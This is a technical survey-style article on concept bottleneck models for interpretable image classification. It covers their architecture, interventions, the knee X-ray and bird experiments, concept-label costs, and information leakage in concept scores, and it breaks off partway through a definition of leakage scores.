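# Concept bottleneck models for interpreting larger neural networks

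## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that produces its answer in two steps. It first scores a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name and check in the input, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "striped wing" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes the answer from those scores alone. If the model grades a knee as severely arthritic, a person can see which scores raised the grade, and can change a score to see how the grade responds.

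An ordinary neural network turns pixels or words into an answer through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers in between have no names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-step design its present name and adapted it to modern networks, but the idea is older. In 2009, systems for face recognition and animal identification already predicted attributes first and then used them to predict labels. These systems became less common when networks trained directly from input to answer surpassed their accuracy, and researchers came to think that using readable concepts made a model less accurate.

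### Backbone, concept layer and label predictor

The large network that reads the raw input is the backbone. Given an input *x*, it produces a long list of numbers, the activations *a*, which designers usually take from the layer just before the network's own answer. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. The concept layer turns the activations into one score per concept, and the label predictor turns the concept scores into the answer. With *f*, *g* and *h* for the three parts, the whole model is a chain:

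*x* → *a* = *f*(*x*) → *ĉ* = *g*(*a*) → *ŷ* = *h*(*ĉ*)

A hat marks the model's estimate; *c* and *y* without hats are the true concept values and the true answer. Notation differs between papers. For example, Koh and colleagues combine the backbone and the concept layer into one function, *g*, and write the model as *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The simplest concept layer computes a separate weighted sum of the activations for each concept, then uses the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), to convert each sum to a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the concept is probably present, and a score near 0 means it is probably absent. To learn the weights, the designers need concept labels, which record the value of each concept for each training example. The finished model doesn't need labels because it scores the concepts itself.

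In the usual design, as *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the backbone and concept layer can be as complex as the task requires, but designers keep the label predictor simple enough for people to follow, most often by using a single linear layer. There are also usually far fewer concepts than activations. People can therefore follow how a CBM gets from concept scores to a label, but not how the backbone produced a score of 0.8 for "bone spur".

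A CBM computes its answer from its concept scores, so editing a score can change the answer. Reading concepts out of a network is not enough to make a CBM. Researchers have long trained probes, small classifiers that detect some property in a network's activations. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, relay the standard objection that the network may not use what the probe detects. A model that predicts concepts and the answer separately from the same activations isn't a CBM either, because editing its concept predictions doesn't change the answer.

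### A worked example

Knab and colleagues illustrate such an edit with a photograph of a living room. The concept layer scores brightness at 0.6, "indoor" at 0.8 and "bed" at 0.8, although the room contains no bed. Suppose the label predictor computes a score for "bedroom" with the weights in the table below, which are invented for the illustration, and outputs "bedroom" when the total is above zero and "living room" when it is below.

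| Concept | Weight | Predicted score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Indoor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bed | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| Total | | | 1.4 | | −1.8 |

The contributions show that the model first answers "bedroom" because of a bed it wrongly detected, which outweighs everything else. A user who sees the mistake sets the bed score to 0. The total drops from 1.4 to −1.8, the probability of "bedroom" (the sigmoid of the total) drops from 0.80 to 0.14, and the answer changes to "living room". Replacing a predicted concept score with another value, usually the true one, and recomputing the answer is called an intervention. It requires no retraining.

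We can use the same arithmetic to answer hypothetical questions. If the original room had been darker, with a brightness of 0.1, the total would have been 1.9 instead of 1.4. The arithmetic also helps us locate faults. In this example, the concept layer wrongly detected a bed, and the weights were reasonable. If the answer had stayed "bedroom" after the correction, we would have suspected the label predictor.

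Many CBMs pass the label predictor the raw score from before the sigmoid, and on that scale a concept that is certainly present would need an infinite value. Users usually work around this by inserting the 95th percentile of the raw scores observed for that concept to mean "present", and the 5th percentile to mean "absent" (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*).

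An intervention changes only a number in the model. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that grades arthritis partly from swelling. Correcting its swelling score may well improve the grade because swelling and arthritis tend to occur together, even if making a patient's knee swell would never cause arthritis.

### What the design assumes

By construction, a CBM's answer depends on the input only through the concept scores. For that answer to be good, the true concepts must contain all the information that the input holds about the true answer. This condition is written *y* ⊥ *x* | *c* ("*y* is independent of *x* given *c*"), or equivalently *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *c*). Papers on CBMs often call it the Markov assumption. A concept list that satisfies it is called complete.

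The structure of a concept bottleneck model guarantees that its label is computed from the concept scores, but nothing guarantees that the scores match the concepts they are named after. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles from a concept list without "scales". A lizard and a salamander may match on every concept in the list. If the scores report only those concepts, the label predictor receives the same numbers for both animals and must give both the same answer, whatever its weights. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete lists as the normal case, since labelling many concepts for every training example is expensive and nobody can foresee every property a task will need.

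When the concept list is too limited to predict the answer well, designers can accept the loss of accuracy or lengthen the list, which gives the reader more to check. If they train for accuracy anyway, the concept scores may start to carry information that helps predict the answer but isn't part of the concepts' meaning, a problem known as leakage. Designers can also add a side channel, a path that lets information reach the answer without passing through the named concepts. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds one when the list is insufficient, using a second predictor that maps the activations straight to the answer and supplements the predictor that reads the concepts.

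A side channel weakens the main attraction of the design because a user can no longer intervene on one concept in isolation. In the living-room example, setting the bed score to zero may change little if the activations that suggested a bed still affect the answer through the side channel. Koh and colleagues exclude models with side channels from their definition for this reason.

### Where the concepts come from

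Knab and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred works on CBMs, with two from 2020, two from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. They attribute part of the acceleration to large language models and vision-language models, which made concepts easy to obtain. They classify the works by the parts of the model (input, concepts, output) and by how the model is trained. They also distinguish semantics, which is deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, from grounding, which is connecting each concept to patterns in the data. Earlier work tended to merge the two.

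Top-down methods start with a list of concepts, written by experts or proposed by a language model, and then train the concept layer to detect them. If no human has labelled the concepts, another model, usually CLIP or one of its relatives, can supply surrogate labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to produce similar vectors for matching pairs and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. The similarity between the vectors for a photograph and a phrase such as "striped wing" can then serve as a concept score.

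Bottom-up methods first find patterns, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then name them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE as a small network that learns to reconstruct a backbone's activations through a hidden layer, typically much wider than the activations, under a penalty that keeps most hidden units at zero for any given input. Ideally, each unit responds to one recognisable pattern, which a person or a language model can then try to name.

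Listing concepts in advance and naming units afterwards both have problems. A list drawn up in advance may omit concepts the task needs or include ones the backbone cannot detect. De Santis and colleagues describe a name attached afterwards as only a hypothesis about what the unit does. Knab and colleagues add that relying on CLIP may replace one demanding assumption, a fully labelled dataset, with another, a pretrained model that covers the domain.

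More than 80% of the surveyed papers use only images, and nearly all of them deal with classification. Few cover text, video, tables or time series, so most of what researchers know about CBMs concerns images.

### Joining the concept model to a large network

A CBM can stand in three different relations to the large network behind it, and the relation determines what its explanations are about.

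Koh and colleagues turn a network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept. A concept loss trains each neuron to match its concept label, and a task loss trains the network to give correct answers. Their experiments vary the order and weight of the two losses. Training also changes the backbone, so the concept scores describe the model that gives the answers, and no separate original model remains to be explained.

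A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM) is built on a backbone network that has already been trained and whose weights stay fixed. Designers train only a concept layer and a new label predictor on top of the backbone's activations. This takes far less compute than training the whole network, and the examples used to teach the concepts need not come from the backbone's training data. But because the new label predictor replaces the network's original final layer, the CBM and the original network may give different answers even though they share the same activations.

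A concept model can be trained to imitate a large network, with the network's output as its target whether or not that output is correct. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate concept extractor and a decision tree to minimise the distance between the tree's output and the black box's. The original network can stay in use. In *DiConStruct* (2024), for example, the black box keeps making the decisions, and the concept model runs beside it to explain them.

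Some systems mix these arrangements. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen backbone and chooses concepts by how well they account for the outputs of a black-box "teacher" trained on the same backbone, but trains the final label predictor on the true labels.

### Three questions behind the word "faithful"

Authors call a concept model faithful in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

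Concept faithfulness is how well a score tracks the concept it is named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) defines a faithful concept layer as one that minimises the expected error between its scores and the true concepts, E[*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*)), *c*)], where *L* measures the mismatch and the average is taken over data from the actual task. A "bed" detector that works on furniture catalogues may fail on holiday snapshots, so if the model has to classify snapshots, only the detector's performance on those counts.

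A concept bottleneck model's answer can depend on more than its concepts. A side channel is easy to spot because it appears in the diagram of the model, but leakage, where a concept score carries extra information, doesn't appear there. Almudévar and colleagues observe that CBM training pushes each score to contain all the information about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a "young" score that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model answer "male". A test of how accurately that score picks out young people could miss this problem.

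Fidelity is how closely the concept model's behavior matches that of the original network, so it applies only when there is an original to compare with. Researchers measure it as the distance between the two models' outputs, or as the share of inputs on which they agree. It doesn't depend on whether those outputs are correct. If the large network treats a hospital's stamp on an X-ray as a sign of disease, a perfect copy makes the same mistake. Usage varies, and Espinosa Zarlenga's "task fidelity" means accuracy against the true labels.

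A jointly trained CBM with accurate concept scores and no side channel can still reveal nothing about another network trained on the same images. A surrogate can match a black box's outputs on every test input even if its concept scores are misnamed. If the names are correct, matching outputs still would not prove that the black box uses those concepts, since different calculations can produce the same outputs.

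## The first experiments: knee X-rays and bird photographs

The 2009 animal-recognition model of Lampert and colleagues gives each class a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes that applies to every animal in the class. *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) used the same scheme for birds and added help from a human user. The user answers questions such as "Is the belly striped?", and the system combines the answers with the output of its own attribute detectors to identify the species.

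Koh and colleagues also used fixed lists and human answers in their 2020 experiments. They wanted to know whether a modern network loses accuracy when it has to base its answers on named concepts, and whether correcting those concepts improves the answers.

### The two tasks

The first task is to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects data on patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. Radiologists supplied both the severity grades and the concept labels. Two of them read each X-ray for the grade and for joint space narrowing, and a third settled the more serious disagreements. One reader judged everything else. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 available concepts that were absent from at least 95% of the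 training data. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, joint space narrowing and sclerosis (hardened bone) in different parts of the knee.

Apart from joint space narrowing, the radiologists assessed the concepts only in patients who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else. This made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3. The filled-in labels follow from the patients' grades rather than from a radiologist's assessment of the concepts.

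The second task is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. The dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe gathering the images from Flickr and taking 312 yes-or-no attributes, grouped under 28 headings such as belly colour, from an online tool for identifying birds. For each image, one non-expert worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled the attributes. Koh and colleagues cleaned these labels and kept 112 attributes as concepts.

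Both models started from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and were then trained further. The bird model's label predictor is linear, while the knee model's is a small three-layer network, which makes its path from concepts to grade harder to interpret. Caltech, which hosts the bird data, warns that some of the test images may also be in ImageNet. If the backbone was trained on them, every bird result below could look better than it should, with or without a bottleneck.

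### Three ways to train

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- **Independent.** The concept layer and its backbone learn to predict the concept labels. Separately, the label predictor learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential.** The concept layer learns first, in the same way. The label predictor then learns from the predicted scores, mistakes included. If the concept layer often confuses red with reddish-brown, the label predictor can learn to give those scores less weight.
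- **Joint.** All the parts learn together. For each training example, the loss is

*L*(*ŷ*, *y*) + λ · Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*ĉ*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ)

The first term is the task loss, and the second is the sum of the concept losses, one for each concept *j*, weighted by λ. As λ approaches zero, the result is a standard network, and as λ grows very large, the concept layer learns only to match its labels, as in sequential training. In between, the model can move a concept score away from its label if that improves the task prediction. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, the values that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high.

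### Accuracy with and without the bottleneck

The table gives the errors on test images. Knee errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), a typical distance between prediction and truth. Grade errors are in steps on the scale from 0 to 3, and concept errors are in standard deviations. Bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
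|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee X-rays. The sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network, and the independent model's small lead is within the variation between training runs. On the bird photographs, the bottleneck reduced accuracy, though joint training recovered most of the loss. A network that predicted concepts and species side by side, and so was not a CBM, was more accurate than the joint model, misidentifying the species in 16.2% of photographs.

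The standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to read the concepts from its activations. The probes were clearly worse than the concept layers. On birds, the average F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, was 0.77 for the probes and 0.92 for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues conclude that designers who know which concepts they want should train the network on them from the start. The same problem could affect post-hoc CBMs, which have to find their concepts in a backbone that was not trained on them.

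Concept labels can also make up for missing training examples. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model did as well as the standard network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple case in which all the relationships are linear. They compare how far an independent CBM and a standard model each fall short of the best possible predictor as the training set grows, and show that

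excess error of the CBM / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((*k*/*d*)·σ*ʏ*² + σ*ᴄ*²) / (σ*ʏ*² + σ*ᴄ*²)

Here *k* is the number of concepts, *d* is the number of input values, and σ*ʏ*² and σ*ᴄ*² are the amounts of noise in the answer and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and nine times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts (invented figures), the bound is about 0.11. A CBM therefore gains most when the input is large, the answer is noisy, and the concepts are few and cleanly labelled. This advantage did not appear in the bird experiments, where the standard and joint models stayed ahead of the other two at every training set size.

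### Correcting concepts one by one

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept scores with the recorded labels, simulating an expert who never makes mistakes. For the knee X-rays, they first used separate validation data to measure how much correcting each concept alone improved the predicted grade. They then corrected concepts in the test cases, from most to least useful. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

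The independent model was slightly worse than the other two before any correction, but the best of the three once all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what correction supplies, while the other two had learned from predicted scores, which have a different distribution.

Two further knee experiments show that a designer can't predict from accuracy alone whether corrections will work. In the first, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1. Its concept scores matched the true values less well, and replacing them with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate. In the second, they swapped the three-layer label predictor for a linear one. Accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. This is a drawback for the method because the linear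 predictor is the one people can interpret.

For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in groups, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. They corrected the groups in random order, and the error fell substantially only after several groups. The independent model again responded best. They suspected this was partly due to the percentile workaround, which the sequential and joint models need because their label predictors take raw scores as input. A joint model that used probabilities instead responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

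The benefit of correcting concepts varies a good deal between tasks. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) corrected the wrong concept predictions of models that diagnose cancer from scans. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one (guessing gives 0.5). Correction raised it from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses. In the lung data, the concept and malignancy labels both come from radiologists' ratings, which may explain part of the larger gain.

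All these tests assume that the person correcting the model is right. The knee labels used as corrections came mostly from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but add that only careful studies with real users could show this.

### Changing the background

A standard network may learn to recognise a bird partly by its surroundings. To test whether CBMs avoid this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species appeared in its own randomly chosen type of place. In the test images, they reshuffled which species went with which place, so a robin that had always appeared against the sky might now stand on a grassy plain.

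The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Many species have black wings, for example, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, and the background is a poor clue to whether a bird has them. They call this a toy experiment and don't expect every concept list to protect against every shift.

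Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, checked more directly how much information about the background gets into the concept scores. They used a similar dataset with only land and water backgrounds and trained a classifier to predict the background. The classifier was right 90.1% of the time using a standard network's activations, 72.8% using the scores of a post-hoc CBM built on CLIP, and 53.0%, barely better than chance, using the scores of a CBM trained on human labels.

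### One list of concepts for each species

The original bird labels are noisy. One worker might call a belly red where another calls it reddish-brown. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that corrupting 10% of the labels in the bird data cut accuracy by 16.6%, and corrupting 30% cut it by 51%, mostly because of the wrong concept labels.

Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow received the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes that the vote had assigned to at least ten species, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. The vote removes a lot of noise, but it also labels parts that a photograph doesn't show and gives females and young birds the colours of the majority. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) adds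 that the vote can make a model less fair.

The vote has a more basic consequence for what the concept scores mean. Write *m*(*y*) for the list of majority values of species *y*. After the vote, *c* = *m*(*y*) for every photograph, so the species fixes all the concepts. The design is supposed to work in the order

image → concepts → species

but a network can get every concept label right by working in the order

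image → species → *m*(species) → species

The network recognises the bird's species from whatever features of the image help, then predicts the concepts associated with that species. It can therefore score perfectly on "black wings" without using the part of the image that shows the wings.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with what the workers had recorded for each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A concept layer that exactly reproduced the workers' records would therefore score about 82% on the species-level labels, while the CBMs of Koh and colleagues scored about 97%. Worker error explains some of the gap, but agreement rises only to 84% among the labels that workers were sure of. To score much higher, a model has to predict what is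 typical of the species.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the original per-photograph concept labels. The best was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 76% to 80% for the CBMs of 2020. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and an image can contain degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label doesn't record. But the gap of about forty points is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

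They also tested which part of an image a model uses. They built a model in which each concept score depends on a single patch of the image, 33 pixels wide, and checked whether the patch lay near the right part of the bird. When the model was trained on species-level labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The model often predicted body concepts from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on the per-photograph labels instead changed the figures to 59% and 46%.

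The vote also makes the bird interventions look better than they should. The "true" values that Koh and colleagues inserted were the species-level ones, except that they set a concept to zero when the relevant part wasn't visible. Each species has its own combination of values, so correcting all the visible concepts nearly tells the model the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic. The knee data has less of this problem because two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, but the filled-in zeros still cause some of it.

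### What expert labels cost

Concept labels for birds are easy to collect because almost anyone can see whether a bill is black. In an example from the 2011 bird-identification system, a user answered that question in 4.3 seconds. At that speed, answering one question for each of the 28 attribute groups in every CUB photograph would take roughly 390 hours, which a crowd of workers can share. Medical concepts are harder to label because they require specialists, who are scarce.

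*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) shows how much work it takes to label concepts. Two dermatologists agreed on 48 terms for describing skin disease, and one of them, with six years of experience, went through 3,230 images from one collection and marked every term that applied. Other dermatologists independently labelled a sample and agreed with 94% of the labels. Only 22 of the 48 concepts appeared in 50 or more images, the number Daneshjou and colleagues needed to train a reliable detector, so their own CBM used only those 22. Two earlier skin datasets with expert concept labels had 200 and 1,011 images, with seven concepts each, all chosen for diagnosing melanoma.

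Estimates from outside CBM research are just as discouraging. In *Learned representation-guided diffusion models for large-image generation* (2023), a pathologist took 5 to 10 seconds to describe one small patch of a tissue image. At 10 seconds each, describing the 15 million patches in one breast cancer collection would take about 40,000 hours. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) reports that one expert needed nearly six months to label 300 biomedical abstracts with concepts.

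Koh and colleagues saw the need for concept labels as a drawback but thought it manageable in medicine. A new training example may require an invasive or expensive procedure, while a doctor who is already examining an X-ray can note a few extra findings with little extra effort. This works for data that doctors have yet to read, but does little for the large existing archives without concept labels. A new task with new concepts also requires another round of labelling.

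Labelling only some of the patients is a poor substitute for labelling all of them. When Ma and Gilhuijs trained a standard CBM with concept labels for 10% of its patients, it barely learned the concepts, with average AUCs of 0.619 for breast masses, 0.650 for breast calcifications and 0.597 for lung nodules. Its diagnoses of the breast images stayed close to those of an ordinary network, so a hospital that checked only the diagnoses would not have noticed that the concept scores were close to guesswork. They raised the AUCs to 0.741, 0.787 and 0.642 by also giving the model the frequency of each concept in benign and in malignant cases. They calculated those frequencies from the training patients, so a hospital would still need a source for these statistics, most likely older expert labels.

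## Extra information hidden in the concept layer

A concept score can be right about its concept and still carry other information to the label predictor. Suppose a model has to tell apart two species of woodpecker. Both always have spotted wings, and "spotted wing" is the model's only concept. The true concept value is the same in every photograph, so a label predictor that received only that value could only guess.

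However, the score can take any value between 0 and 1. If the concept layer gives species A a score of 0.62 and species B a score of 0.58, both count as "spotted" and concept accuracy is 100%. If the label predictor then applies a weight of 100 and a constant of −60 (invented figures), its total is 2 for species A and −2 for species B. The sigmoid turns these totals into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the bird is species A, so the model names every bird correctly.

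Now a user confirms that the wings are spotted by setting the score to 1. The total becomes 40 for both species, and the model outputs "A" for every bird. Half the answers are now wrong, even though the user entered a true value, because the edit erased the 0.04 difference that separated the species. Joint training encourages this kind of leakage because any change to a score that improves the answer lowers the task loss.

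### The first signs

A year after the first CBMs, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, they trained models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. If a score carries only its concept, such a model should predict the grade about as well as a predictor given that concept's true value. The table gives the errors in the grade, with the range across the ten concepts.

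| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The sequential and independent models behaved roughly as expected. The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, whichever concept it had, so its single unit must have carried information about the grade that the concept doesn't contain. Margeloiu and colleagues used the same weight on the concept loss as Koh and colleagues, whose joint knee model had improved when they corrected its concepts. A model can therefore respond well to corrections and still be able to leak extra information through its concepts.

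In a later experiment, a researcher found leakage in models trained on the bird photographs. The researcher used the labels that workers had given each photograph instead of the majority vote, so the species no longer determined the concept labels. The joint model named about 70% of the test birds correctly and the sequential model about 40%. When the researcher replaced all the concept scores with values from the human labels, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint model and 30% for the sequential one, while an independent model reached 50%. The replacement removed the information outside the concepts that had given the joint model its lead.

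The same researcher then took two joint models from separate training runs and fed the concept scores of one into the label predictor of the other. Accuracy hardly changed, so both models had encoded the extra information in much the same way. This depended on both models starting from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. With two models trained from scratch, the same swap reduced accuracy a lot. Models trained with very different weights on the concept loss were also less compatible.

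Most of the extra information sat in concepts that rarely vary. The researcher compared the joint models' scores with those of a sequential model and found the largest differences in concepts that are absent from nearly every photograph or present in nearly every one. Such a concept is little help in identifying the species by itself, so its score can carry other information. Freezing the label predictor would not have prevented this, because the sequential model's label predictor was more accurate with the joint models' scores than with the scores it was trained on.

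### Whether a score comes from the right part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues also traced the bird concepts back to the photographs using saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a chosen output. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. The independent model did no better than the joint one. Margeloiu and colleagues add that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept models, so the maps are weak evidence by themselves.

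Covering part of the image is a more direct test. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out one part of each bird and measured how much the concept scores changed. Covering the part that a concept describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a blacked-out tail. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the change was 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated part.

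Birds of one species share their colours, so a network can infer the tail's colour from the head's. To remove such clues, Raman and colleagues drew images in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. Their networks identified every shape correctly. The researchers then searched for the changes to pixels outside a concept's position that would most alter that concept's score. These changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 in every network and by more than 0.9 in those with seven layers.

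Images altered in this way do not resemble the training data. When Raman and colleagues compared only unaltered images that shared a concept value, the score for that concept differed by at most 0.06 on average, provided the training data covered half of the possible concept combinations. More varied training data therefore helped with ordinary images. Early stopping, weight penalties and training on altered images did not solve the problem of deliberate changes without reducing accuracy.

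Raman and colleagues treat the location problem as separate from leakage. A network that infers the majority-vote concepts from the species can match every label exactly. Its scores then leak no extra information, so a leakage test would not detect that they don't come from the parts the concepts name.

### Why a concept loss does not prevent leakage

Almudévar and colleagues explain leakage in terms of mutual information, *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures how much knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. Let *z*ⱼ be the raw score for concept *j* and *c*ⱼ its label. Training on concept labels increases *I*(*z*ⱼ; *c*ⱼ), but a unit that encoded the entire photograph would also satisfy that goal perfectly.

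A true bottleneck needs a second condition:

*I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ) = 0

Once the true concept value is known, the score should contain no other information about the image. The woodpecker scores of 0.62 and 0.58 break this condition because they differ between birds with the same concept value.

Almudévar and colleagues propose a minimal CBM, which adds a third term to the loss. For yes-or-no concepts and up to constant factors, the training loss is

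*L*(*ŷ*, *y*) + β · Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*ĉ*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ) + γ · Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *t*(*c*ⱼ))²

where *t*(*c*ⱼ) is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The new term pulls every photograph with spotted wings towards the same raw score, whatever its species. During training the model also adds random noise to each score, which blurs small differences. An intervention becomes simple as well: to mark a concept as present, the user inserts 3, with no need for the percentile workaround.

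To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes off the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict each missing attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. The "leak" columns below show how much adding the scores reduced uncertainty about the attribute, as a percentage of its total uncertainty. MPI3D contains pictures of simple objects, and the task is to name the shape. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

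| Model | MPI3D leak | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leak | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bird leak | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0 | 100.0% | 19.8 | 72.1% | 3.8 | 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1 | 99.9% | 18.5 | 73.8% | 3.8 | 77.6% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7% | 18.0 | 72.4% | 3.4 | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0% | 18.1 | 70.8% | 2.8 | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9% | 17.6 | 70.5% | 2.4 | 73.5% |

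On MPI3D, the ordinary CBM reached 99.9% accuracy on a task that its concepts barely support. Removing the leakage lowered accuracy to 24.9%, although every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. Two earlier designs that restrict what leaves the concept layer by building on rounded yes-or-no concepts scored 24.2%.

The new term worked much less well on photographs. It hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and the drop on bird photographs was not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult when images vary a lot. Even so, minimal CBMs with low or medium γ gained the most from concept corrections on both datasets, where correcting many concepts in an ordinary CBM could make its answers worse.

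Some of the leaked information did not help with the task. On MPI3D, the ordinary CBM's scores removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about an attribute unrelated to the answer. Neural networks often keep such information because nothing in training removes it. For the minimal CBMs, this figure was zero at every setting of γ.

### Two leakage scores

Almudévar and colleagues could measure leakage because they knew which attributes they had left out, but a designer with an ordinary dataset doesn't know what is missing. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures of leakage that require only the concept labels, the concept scores and the answers.

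The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more a concept score reveals about the answer than the true concept does:

CTLⱼ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ⱼ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ⱼ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *H*(*y*) is the entropy of the answer, its total uncertainty, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the two woodpeckers are equally common, *H*(*y*) is one bit. The true concept gives no information about the species, so *I*(*c*; *y*) is 0, while the scores of 0.62 and 0.58 identify it completely, so *I*(*ĉ*; *y*) is one bit. The CTL is therefore 1, the maximum.

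The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

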